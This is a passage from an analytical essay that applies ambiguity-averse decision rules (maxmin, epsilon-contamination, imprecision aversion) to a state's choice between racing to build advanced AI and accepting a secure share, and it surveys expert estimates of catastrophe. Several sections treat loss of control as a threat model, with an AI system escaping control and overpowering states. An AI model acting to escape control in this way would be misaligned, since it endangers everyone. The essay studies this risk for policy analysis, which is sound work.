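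If the share is worth between 0.322 and 0.694, the better option depends on the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a prior set to a committee whose members hold different opinions, and notes that it is unclear how to act when they disagree about what to do. A maxmin actor takes the share throughout this range. An expected-utility actor using the middle prior would choose differently only if the share were worth between 0.322 and 0.491. A more optimistic single prior would widen that gap. With the 0.576 from the earlier example, the expected-utility actor would turn down shares worth between 0.322 and 0.576 that a maxmin actor would accept.

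Accepting a share worth 0.45 wouldn't show that a state was following the maxmin rule, because it might have a single pessimistic prior, like the one in the earlier example that valued the race at about 0.41. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022) gives a test that covers maxmin and many related models. For ambiguity aversion to explain a choice that expected utility can't, choosing at random among the available options must do better than that choice in every state of the world, while no single option does.

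An example from Troffaes meets this test. A coin has between a 28% and a 70% chance of landing heads, and one of six options pays 2.35 either way. That option's lowest expected payoff across the range is the highest of the six, but it isn't the best option under any single probability in the range. Another option pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing randomly between these two, with a 20% chance of taking the one that pays 4 on tails, gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

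If every way of racing would end in catastrophe in the same state, choosing among them at random would still yield 0 in that state, so no such lottery could beat the guaranteed share in every state. An ordinary expected-utility actor might therefore also choose the share, as the maxmin argument recommends, but a maxmin actor would accept it without having to believe that the unfavourable odds are the right ones.

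### Why a terrible outcome is not enough

The third premise is about expected utility, so it requires more than the common argument that racing could end in human extinction. That argument would be enough under Wald's criterion, which looks only at the worst outcome. But the maxmin actor rejects a share of 0.3, for example, even though it is clearly better than catastrophe, because the race has an expected utility of 0.322 even under the worst prior.

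The odds can also make the argument fail for a share of 0.45. Suppose the actor is confident that the chance of catastrophe is at most 1% and the chance of victory otherwise is at least 60%. The lower value of racing is then 0.99 × 0.64, or about 0.63, so the actor should race, even though the worst outcome is as terrible as before. Rendall and colleagues say it would be foolish to ignore warnings about existential danger even if one thinks they are probably unfounded. That is a good reason to include priors on which the warnings are correct, but the argument also depends on how much probability those priors assign to disaster.

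The severity of the outcome still matters because it affects the expected utility. In the example with at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, the guaranteed share would be the better choice if catastrophe had a utility below about −18 and the other utilities stayed the same. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) account for severity in their model of two states deciding whether to pause. They measure the harm from uncontrolled AI relative to the benefit of a safe win, and allow the harm to be larger.

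Suppose victory is worth 1, conquest 0 and catastrophe −4, and the share is worth 0.5, halfway between conquest and victory. Under the running example's most favourable prior for the race, the race is worth 0.665 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.465. The share is better even under that prior, so the actor doesn't need the maxmin rule. With the running example's own utilities, a share halfway between conquest and victory is worth 0.55, and the better option depends on the prior. Whether the argument needs a special rule for ambiguity can therefore depend on how much worse the actor thinks catastrophe is than conquest.

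Some governments may rank conquest below catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might follow the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. Suppose such a government gives catastrophe a utility of 0 and conquest −0.2. The value of racing then ranges from 0.196 to 0.608, and is about 0.38 under the middle prior. A secure share worth 0.45 now beats the race even for an expected-utility actor with the middle prior, because a race can end in conquest. Officials who use the slogan to justify racing must therefore reject the premise that the share is secure, and think that the alternative to racing is defeat.

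## What the set of priors must contain

The third premise requires at least one prior under which the race is worth less than the share, and imprecise odds alone do not guarantee one. Suppose the actor thinks that q, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, is between 15% and 20%, and that w, the chance of winning if it does not, is between 53% and 57%. Under the worst prior in this set, the race is still worth 0.80 × 0.577, or about 0.46, so a maxmin actor would turn down a share worth 0.45.

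In general, if C is the prior set and V(P) is the expected utility of racing under a prior P, the maxmin actor takes a share worth s over the race exactly when

min V(P) < s, where the minimum runs over all P in C.

If the two sides are equal, the actor is indifferent. With the running example's utilities, V(P) is the chance of victory plus a tenth of the chance of conquest. For a share worth 0.45, C must therefore contain a prior with

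chance of victory + 0.1 × chance of conquest < 0.45.

The share is better when q > 1 − s/(0.1 + 0.9w). The table shows how high q, the chance of catastrophe, has to be for the share to be better.

| Chance of victory if no catastrophe (w) | Threshold for q, share worth 0.45 | Threshold for q, share worth 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2% | 13% |
| 50% | 18% | 27% |
| 55% | 24% | 33% |
| 60% | 30% | 38% |
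| 70% | 38% | 45% |

The actor needs to take only one combination above the threshold seriously.

A set of priors can cover a wide range of odds without including such a combination. If q is between 1% and 20% and w is between 60% and 95%, racing is worth between 0.51 and about 0.95. This actor knows much less about the race than the one in the first example, but it should still turn down a share worth 0.45, because racing is worth more under every prior in the set. If q is instead between 24% and 26% and w is between 49% and 51%, the actor knows the odds quite precisely, and the share is better than racing under every prior.

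Around the running example's middle prior, where q is 17.5% and w is 55%, a little ambiguity is enough to make an actor settle for a share worth 0.45, because racing is worth only 0.491 under that prior. Ranges of about 14.7% to 20.3% for q and 51.6% to 58.4% for w bring the lower value of racing down to 0.45. These ranges are less than a quarter as wide as those in the running example. For a share worth 0.40, they would have to be about half as wide as those in the running example. An actor that starts out more optimistic, or whose share is smaller, needs more ambiguity before it settles.

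### Ambiguity about winning and about catastrophe

An actor might be confident about one of the two chances but not the other. For example, a government might trust its safety researchers' estimate of the chance of catastrophe but have little idea how far its rival has got. The next table holds one chance at its middle value while the other varies over its full range.

| What the actor is unsure about | Lower value of racing | Upper value of racing |
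| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning (q = 17.5%, w from 40% to 70%) | 0.380 | 0.602 |
| Catastrophe (w = 55%, q from 5% to 30%) | 0.417 | 0.565 |
| Both | 0.322 | 0.694 |

Either source of ambiguity is enough on its own to make the actor accept a share worth 0.45. For a share worth 0.40, ambiguity about winning is enough on its own, but the other source is not. The actor accepts a share worth 0.35 only if both sources are present.

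Ambiguity about winning has the larger effect for two reasons. Starting from the middle prior, reducing w by one percentage point lowers the value of racing by about 0.0074, while raising q by one point lowers it by about 0.0060. The worst value of w is also 15 points from the middle, compared with 12.5 points for q. Both reasons depend on the invented figures. If catastrophe were much worse than conquest, changes in q would matter more.

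People who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is could therefore accept the same share for different reasons. Someone who is sure that the chance of catastrophe is 17.5% would accept it if they took seriously odds of winning (w) just below 49.5%. Someone who is sure that w is 55% would accept it if they took seriously a 24.4% chance of catastrophe. But an official who thinks catastrophe is impossible and doubts only whether the country would win would value the race at 0.46 at worst and narrowly prefer it to the share.

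### Contamination: a best estimate that might be wrong

Ranges for q and w may be an unnatural way to describe an actor that has a best estimate but does not fully trust it. The contamination model describes this actor with a base prior μ and a number e between 0 and 1. The actor trusts μ with weight 1 − e and lets anything happen with weight e. Its prior set consists of every prior of the form

(1 − e)μ + er,

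where r can be any prior at all. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, interpret e as the actor's fear that its conviction is completely wrong and that it knows nothing about the true odds.

The lower value is easy to find because the worst choice of r puts all its probability on the worst outcome:

lower value = (1 − e) × (expected utility under μ) + e × (utility of the worst outcome).

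With the middle prior as μ and catastrophe as the worst outcome, the lower value of racing is (1 − e) × 0.491 + e × 0. This falls below 0.45, the value of the guaranteed share, once e exceeds about 8.3%. An actor should therefore race if it gives its best estimate a weight of 92%, but settle if the weight is 91%. For a share worth 0.40, the threshold for e rises to about 18.5%. With the more optimistic base prior from the first worked example, which valued the race at 0.576, the threshold is about 22% for a share worth 0.45.

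Moving a weight of 8.3% onto catastrophe reduces the chances of victory and conquest in the same proportion, so w stays at 55% while q rises from 17.5% to about 24.4%, the same threshold as before. For the choice between the share and the race, distrusting the whole estimate therefore has the same effect as being unsure about catastrophe alone.

A serious weakness of the model is that its result can depend on outcomes that the actor's best estimate rules out. Suppose there is a fourth outcome with a utility of −4, far worse than catastrophe, and the base prior gives it zero probability. The value of racing under the base prior does not change, but the actor now settles for a share worth 0.45 once e exceeds about 0.9%. Specific ranges for q and w avoid this problem because they do not let the whole weight e fall on whichever outcome is worst.

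The mixture comes from statistics, where by 1964 it was being used to study how well an estimate performs when a fraction e of the measurements contain gross errors of an unknown kind. A similar idea about choice appears in the *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, where Ellsberg describes people who act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, without expecting the worst. In its full version, Ellsberg's index gives a weight ρ to an action's expected payoff under the best guess and 1 − ρ to its lowest expected payoff over the priors that still seem reasonable. The contamination model is the special case in which no prior is excluded as unreasonable. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, had already proposed a different compromise, which relies on a guessed prior but limits the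 worst-case loss.

Nishimura and Ozaki gave axioms for the contamination model. They started with conditions that allow for ambiguity and added two that involve a particular value of e. Under the first, no option is better than a lottery that gives the option's best outcome with probability 1 − e and its worst with probability e. A race can therefore never be better than a known 1 − e chance of victory and e chance of catastrophe. The second condition implies that once the actor has set aside a weight of e for the worst outcome, the rest of its preferences follow the ordinary rules of expected utility. When e is 0, the actor maximises expected utility.

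The original model covers a single choice, but a real race would last for years and the actor would learn along the way. *Sequential ε-Contamination with Learning* (Kato, Nishimura and Ozaki, 2019) extends the model to a sequence of choices, allowing the actor to learn while keeping the actor's plans consistent over time.

### When the two chances are linked

In the running example, q and w vary separately, so the worst prior combines the highest chance of catastrophe with the lowest chance of victory. That combination might not be credible. If AI systems improve very quickly, the leader might be more likely to keep its lead but have less time to find faults in its systems. If they improve slowly, the leader might have more time for safety work, but rivals might also have more time to catch up. An actor unsure which of these will happen would expect q and w to be either both high or both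 low.

Suppose the link is exact, so that w rises in a straight line from 40% to 70% as q rises from 5% to 30%. The value of racing then rises throughout, from 0.437 to 0.511. The lower value is therefore 0.437, compared with 0.322 when q and w can vary separately over the same ranges. The actor should now reject a share worth 0.40, which it would otherwise have accepted, but it still narrowly accepts a share worth 0.45.

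*Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) gives an abstract example of how much a link can matter. The example can be restated with two urns, each containing red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a fair coin that decides which urn a ball will come from. Consider a bet that wins if the ball is black and from the first urn, or red and from the second. The chance of winning could be anything from 0% to 100%. But if the bettor learns that both urns have the same mix, the chance is exactly 50%, even though the mix is still unknown. A bet that wins if the ball is red, whichever urn it comes from, could still have any chance of winning.

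The link between q and w could also go the other way. In a very close race, the actor would be less likely to win and developers would have stronger reasons to skip safety tests. The worst values of q and w would then occur together, and the lower value would be 0.322, as in the original example. An actor that can't rule out either kind of link has to keep that combination in its set.

A fairly loose link in the first direction may not change the decision. If w can be up to ten percentage points below the straight line, but never below 40%, the lower value is about 0.399, so a share worth 0.40 is once again slightly better than racing. Rejecting that share because the dangers offset each other would require good evidence that they do so quite closely.

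### Why averages of priors make no difference

As with the two panels of experts, adding weighted averages of priors never changes an option's lower value. An actor could therefore consider only two scenarios, one in which q is 5% and w is 40%, and another in which q is 30% and w is 70%. It would make the same choices if it considered their convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the two.

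The corners of a convex set are the priors that are not averages of other priors in the set. At least one corner always gives an option its lower value, so checking the corners is enough. The set in the running example has four, one for each combination of an extreme q with an extreme w.

Averaging two priors differs from averaging their values of q and w. In the equal mixture of the two scenarios, the chance of victory is 43.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 17.5%, so w is about 52.7% rather than 55%, the average of the two values of w. Catastrophe is less likely in the first scenario, so that scenario gets more weight once the actor supposes that no catastrophe has happened.

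For the same reason, mixing two priors can link sources of uncertainty that are independent under each prior. In their account of independent sources, Gilboa and Schmeidler pair every prior about one source with every prior about the other, treat the sources as independent within each pair, and then take the closed convex hull. The hull contains priors that link the two sources, but the sources are independent at its corners. If the sources are whether catastrophe occurs and which side would otherwise win, the hull includes the pairing of the highest q with the lowest w, so treating them as independent does not remove the race's worst prior.

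### What fixes the set

So far the ranges for q and w have been assumptions. What an actor "should" do depends on where a real prior set would come from.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set consists of whatever priors make the actor's preferences fit the maxmin rule. On this interpretation, "should" is a matter of consistency. If a government turns down a share worth 0.45 and races, an observer who assumes that it follows the rule can infer that no prior in its set gives the race an expected value below 0.45. The observer then has no basis for saying that the government should have settled.

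Inferring the set from the government's other choices could make the argument less circular. Suppose the government is indifferent between a bet that pays unless a race ends in catastrophe and a known 70% chance of the same prize. Its set must then include a prior with a 30% chance of catastrophe. If enough such choices showed that the set included a prior under which the race was worth less than the share, racing would be inconsistent with them. The government could then accept the share or decide that its earlier choices were too cautious.

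Treating the revealed set as a description of the actor's beliefs is also a problem. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) calls the set's members "decision weights" and argues that the set can make the actor's beliefs look either more ambiguous or less ambiguous than they are. For the second possibility, Nehring cites the economist Marciano Siniscalchi, who shows that the same choices can fit different sets under different rules.

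*A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors* (Siniscalchi, 2005) uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue. One person applies the maxmin rule and considers chances of green between one sixth and one half. Another considers every chance from zero to two thirds, and weights an option's lowest expected utility by three quarters and its highest by one quarter. The two people make the same choices. Siniscalchi's online appendix constructs infinitely many such alternatives for any maxmin preferences.

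The same thing can happen with the race. Suppose q is fixed at 17.5%. A maxmin actor that considers values of w between 40% and 70% would choose exactly like an actor that considers values between 25% and 85% and uses the weights of three quarters and one quarter. Both value the race at 0.380. But if the second actor kept its range and switched to the maxmin rule, it would value the race at only 0.268 and should accept a share worth 0.30. Anyone advising an actor to follow the maxmin rule must therefore know which range it believes, and can't learn this from its choices alone.

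Siniscalchi's solution is to look for priors that do not depend on a particular rule. A prior is plausible in this sense if, within some group of options, the actor chooses like an expected-utility maximiser with that prior, and no other prior fits those choices. The urn example has two plausible priors. One gives green a chance of one half and blue one sixth, and the other reverses these figures. Both descriptions of the person's choices give the same two priors.

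For a maxmin actor whose prior set has finitely many corners, the plausible priors are exactly those corners. In the running example, every option that is most valuable after victory and least valuable after catastrophe has its lowest expected value when q is 30% and w is 40%. A government choosing between two such military AI programmes would therefore choose as if it were sure of those odds. It would use different odds for other kinds of options, such as a fund that paid out only after conquest, which has its lowest expected value when q is 30% and w is 70%.

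This gives "should" a little more force, because a supporter of the share can point out that the government already relies on the unfavourable odds when it compares one way of racing with another. But the maxmin rule still needs a separate defence. As Siniscalchi notes, someone who judged every option by its highest expected utility over the same set would have the same plausible priors. That person would race rather than accept a share worth 0.45. Finding the priors would also be difficult, and Siniscalchi presents the procedure for eliciting them only as a thought experiment.

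Suleymanov (2025) starts with a person's probabilities before and after new information, instead of their choices between options. The model describes the person as having a benchmark prior, which is their initial best guess, and a set of plausible priors that they can't rule out. This approach might suit a government whose intelligence agencies regularly revise their estimates, but the set would still describe the government's thinking without showing whether that thinking is sound.

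Gajdos and colleagues instead make the actor's information part of the theory. They object that the 1989 model doesn't include this information, so nothing in the model supports reading its prior set that way. In their version, someone tells the actor that the true probabilities are somewhere in a set P. The actor then applies the maxmin rule to all of P or to a smaller set within it, and the size of the set used reflects the actor's attitude to imprecision.

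In the most specific form of their theory, the actor shrinks P towards a central prior, called the Steiner point. For a flat shape with straight sides, this is an average of the corners that gives more weight to corners where the boundary turns more sharply. If k measures the actor's aversion to imprecision, from 0 to 1, then

lower value = (1 − k) × (value under the central prior) + k × (lowest value over P).

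If P is the running example's prior set, the race is worth about 0.50 under the central prior, so the formula gives (1 − k) × 0.50 + k × 0.322. The actor should accept a share worth 0.45 if k is above about 28%, and a share worth 0.40 if k is above about 56%. When k is 0, the actor maximises expected utility, and when k is 1, it uses the whole of P. Two governments with the same information and utilities could therefore choose differently without either misreading the evidence. The government more averse to imprecision will accept every share that the other accepts.

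On this interpretation, evidence can show that the government should take certain odds into account, but whether it should settle also depends on k, which is a matter of taste. The exception is shares above about 0.50, which every actor in this version of the theory would accept. Giraud and Tallon argue in *Are Beliefs a Matter of Taste?* that representing information explicitly makes it possible to tell whether someone's beliefs are wrong and whether the mistake matters. A government that had been told q might be 30% but behaved as if q could not exceed 5% would be open to that criticism, while one that knew about the 30% figure and had a low k would not.

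Nehring objects that no central prior is a neutral response to ambiguity, because it depends on how the actor describes the possibilities. Suppose an actor knows nothing about how a race would end. With three outcomes, the central prior gives each a chance of one third, and the race is worth about 0.37. If the actor counts conquest by each of two rivals as a separate outcome, each of the four outcomes gets a chance of one quarter, and the race is worth 0.30. An actor with a k of 0 would reject a share worth 0.35 under the first description and accept it under the second, though the race is the same. This is a strong objection to using k to decide what an actor ought to do. The objection is weaker if k is only meant to describe behaviour, and Gajdos and colleagues deliberately allow people to treat an unknown urn differently when it might contain more colours.

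Nehring also separates beliefs from choices, but does not let the actor shrink the set. The beliefs consist of all the priors that are reasonable given the evidence. Nehring shows that the set in the maxmin rule must be the full set of reasonable priors if the actor's choices are consistent, averse to ambiguity and independent of how it describes the possibilities, and if some more technical conditions hold. On this interpretation, a government could be wrong to race even if its past choices never revealed an unfavourable prior, because the evidence might still make such a prior reasonable. Someone would have to show that it does, perhaps with surveys and forecasts. The theory of Gajdos and colleagues does not explain where the information in P comes from either.

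## What is known about the odds of victory, conquest and catastrophe

Nobody has run a race like this to its end, so the evidence about its odds consists of arguments, expert opinion and comparisons with earlier technologies. This evidence supports wide ranges for both w, the chance of victory if there is no catastrophe, and q, the chance of catastrophe. The low end of the range for w is fairly easy to defend, but the high end for q is harder because it rests on unreliable estimates, and their unreliability is not enough reason to accept a high value.

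### The chance of winning

To estimate w, a government would need to know what its own laboratories can do, what its rival's can do, and how fast both will improve. Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that governments can't know any of these well. Experts disagree even about what current AI systems can do. Some research is secret, and a rival may have stolen results that their owners believe are secure. Governments also keep secrets internally, so the analysts advising a leader may not know everything their own side has learned. A lead in computing hardware offers limited reassurance, because new algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires.

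AI is also doing a growing share of AI research. Drexler expects this to make progress faster and less predictable, because experiments that take fewer resources encourage researchers to try unfamiliar designs, one of which might produce a sudden advance.

Even a government that knew it had better AI could not be sure of winning a conflict. Drexler's examples of weapons that performed unexpectedly in war include tanks and machine guns in the First World War, strategic bombing and radar in the Second, and small drones more recently. If both sides used AI to design weapons and countermeasures, they would fight with systems nobody had tested in war.

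These points make w hard to know, but they don't show that it is low, since a rival's secret programme could be weaker than feared and an untested weapon could work better than expected. Low values of w should be included because two governments can't both have a 60% chance of beating each other, so a government without good evidence that it is the stronger side should take seriously odds of 50% or somewhat less. The running example's lower limit of 40% is therefore reasonable for closely matched rivals, though not for an actor with a large and secure lead.

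Comparisons of American and Chinese models do not narrow the range much. Test scores can show the gap between the two countries' released models, but they don't cover models that laboratories have kept private. To estimate w from such a gap, an actor would also have to know whether the gap will last, and whether the leader could use it to gain dominance before the rival caught up or intervened.

### Whether a lead would bring dominance

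Many supporters of racing think that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI would dominate the rest. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument, such AI could do most or all human work, so whoever controlled it could greatly speed up economic growth and research. The resulting economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority. AI might also improve itself, with each generation rapidly producing a better one. Such an "intelligence explosion" could turn a small lead into a very large one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), predicts that countries with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at almost all cognitive tasks, "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

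Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for dominance. If AI advanced through numbered levels of capability, an actor at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one just behind it. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could delay their manufacture.

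A large lead might also be hard to get. If each improvement takes more resources than the last, followers need fewer resources to catch up than leaders need to advance. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which the top level means withstanding the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A rival that still could not keep up might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

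Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive. For example, AI might help companies secure their models, and better algorithms might let a leader widen its lead. They respond to the possibility of an intelligence explosion by arguing that it would also make humans more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would have a decisive advantage. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make dominance any less likely if humans keep control. In the running example, the greater risk of losing control raises q and leaves w unchanged.

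If a race might end without anyone gaining dominance, the model needs a fourth outcome, stalemate. Suppose that when there is no catastrophe, stalemate has a 50% chance, and that it is worth 0.2, the same as the status quo. Under the middle prior, where q is 17.5% and w is 55%, racing is then worth

0.825 × (0.5 × 0.595 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.328,

compared with 0.491 before. Doubts about dominance therefore weaken the case for racing if stalemate is no better than the present. But a stalemate in which both sides had advanced AI and grew rich from it could be worth more than 0.595, the value of a race that someone wins without a catastrophe. In that case the same doubts would make racing look better.

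### Why a decisive prize makes the race more dangerous

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. They argue that these assumptions, the usual reasons for racing, also make a race extremely dangerous.

One danger is war. To be decisive, an advantage would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, which relies on each side being able to retaliate. A nuclear-armed state that saw its rival approaching such an advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might gamble that a limited attack, perhaps with only cyber or conventional weapons, would not lead to nuclear war. Drexler's example of a limited attack is a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which could destroy electronics for hundreds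 of kilometres around without directly killing anyone.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, could not see American progress, or thought they had a good chance of winning. If rivals did not understand, there would be nobody to race against. Hiding a project of this size would be difficult, since other countries could monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers. If rivals thought they had a good chance of winning, the race would be very close, leaving the United States no spare time for safety work. Good security would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the research, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

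The evidence that a race could lead to war is mostly theoretical. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly started direct military conflicts, but players in a game don't face the consequences that real leaders would. Still, even an additional 10% chance of a war as bad as catastrophe would lower the value of a race under the middle prior from 0.491 to about 0.442. An actor maximising expected utility with that prior would then prefer a secure share worth 0.45.

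The same assumptions make losing control more likely and more harmful. An AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten everyone if it escaped control. It would probably give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities improved very rapidly, because otherwise other states would have time to catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement would also leave little time to develop methods of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument doesn't provide a value for q. But it casts doubt on priors that combine a low chance of catastrophe with a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage, including the most favourable prior in the running example.

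Victory might also be less attractive than the example assumes. The few people controlling a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress was rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The question was not about winning a race, but the answers suggest that experts take the risk of authoritarian rule seriously. If victory had a 25% chance of leading to a dictatorship that citizens valued no more than conquest, it would be worth 0.775 to them instead of 1, and racing would be worth about 0.39 under the middle prior. People who expected to be in charge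 would presumably value victory more highly.

### Surveys of catastrophe

The largest recent survey of AI researchers, from 2023, included a question on the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 2,778 researchers took part and 1,321 answered this question. Their median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe in their model of a race.

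The survey used four wordings to ask about extinction or similar outcomes. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth, so the result doesn't depend on a single odd phrase, though it may depend on who answered. Organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question before it began, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend an event about extinction from AI are likely to be unusually worried about it.

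In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents how likely AI was, under different rates of progress, to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI remained only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would add to the danger because society would have less time to adapt.

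Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report higher figures for a much lower threshold. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, over three rounds in which participants could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued, and a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would. These figures can't be used as estimates of q, because a cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage and leave almost everyone alive.

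The table compares the main results, including those of a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The tournament lasted for months, and participants tried to persuade each other.

| Who answered | Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert forecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%; a quarter gave 1% or more |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%; the middle half gave 0.25% to 12% |
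| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Various experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm from dangerous capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 10% |

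None of these is an estimate of q, the chance of catastrophe if the actor races. An overall estimate also covers the possibility that there is no race or that nobody builds very advanced AI. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 5% chance overall, gives a race a 50% chance, and expects almost no danger without one. Their value for q is about 10%. The estimates that assume rapid progress are closer to what the actor needs, but AI could also progress rapidly without a race.

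If the actor used the survey medians for extinction and similar disasters as values for q anyway, q would range from about 0.4% to 10%. With w at 40%, racing would be worth as little as 0.90 × 0.46, or 0.414, so the maxmin actor would still take a share worth 0.45. But if it was confident that w was at least 50%, racing would be worth at least 0.495 and it should race. For an actor that trusts only the medians, the argument therefore works only if the actor seriously doubts that it would win.

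### Individual estimates from 2026

Several people who work on AI have given higher figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He gave this figure after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists it alongside earlier estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. It also includes Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

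*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is the closest to an estimate of q because it assumes that nobody slows the race down.

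These people are well informed, but they are not a representative sample, and the press is more likely to report a high number than a low one. They may also mean different things by "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the word for literal extinction and others use it more broadly. Still, the individual estimates make it hard to claim that no informed person believes the 30% figure at the top of the running example's range.

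### Whether anyone can estimate these chances

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all such estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are weak evidence of whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

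A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that their estimate of extinction risk is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The second greatly exaggerates the chance of very rare events, yet under one common scoring method it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart. Someone could therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars while overestimating the risk of extinction a thousandfold.

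Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They mention reasons to expect underestimates too, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want governments to restrict people's freedom. This argument is less persuasive when the alternative is a race. A government that races also exposes its citizens to a danger they may not have agreed to, so it owes them reasons to think the danger is small.

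Grossi (2025) raises a more philosophical objection in *What are the odds?*, following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in distinguishing risk from uncertainty. Uncertainty here is roughly the same as ambiguity but also covers undefined odds. Grossi thinks even the list of possibilities may be incomplete for extinction from AI.

Grossi's example is a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in which humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works. The safeguards are that AI never becomes extremely powerful, that humanity bans the research, that powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity, and that people can detect and disable AI systems that would destroy humanity. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

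Small changes in the description alter this figure considerably. Some methods of disabling dangerous AI would rely on other AI systems being safe, so they would not work if AI had dangerous goals. Allowing for this, Grossi's figure rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. If there is also a way to survive that nobody has thought of, with a 50% chance of working, the original 6.25% falls to about 3.1%. With four such ways, each with a 50% chance of working, it falls to about 0.4%. Nobody knows how many there are, so Grossi concludes that we probably can't give even a range for the chance of doom, only figures that depend on assumptions about the unknown possibilities.

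This is a problem for the maxmin argument as well as for people who quote single numbers. The argument requires a set of priors, and without limits on q there is no principled way to choose that set. An actor that rules out no prior has to judge the race by its worst outcome, as under Wald's criterion, and would accept almost any guaranteed share. The argument works as intended only if the actor knows enough to rule out some priors but not enough to settle on one.

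### How distrust can widen the range

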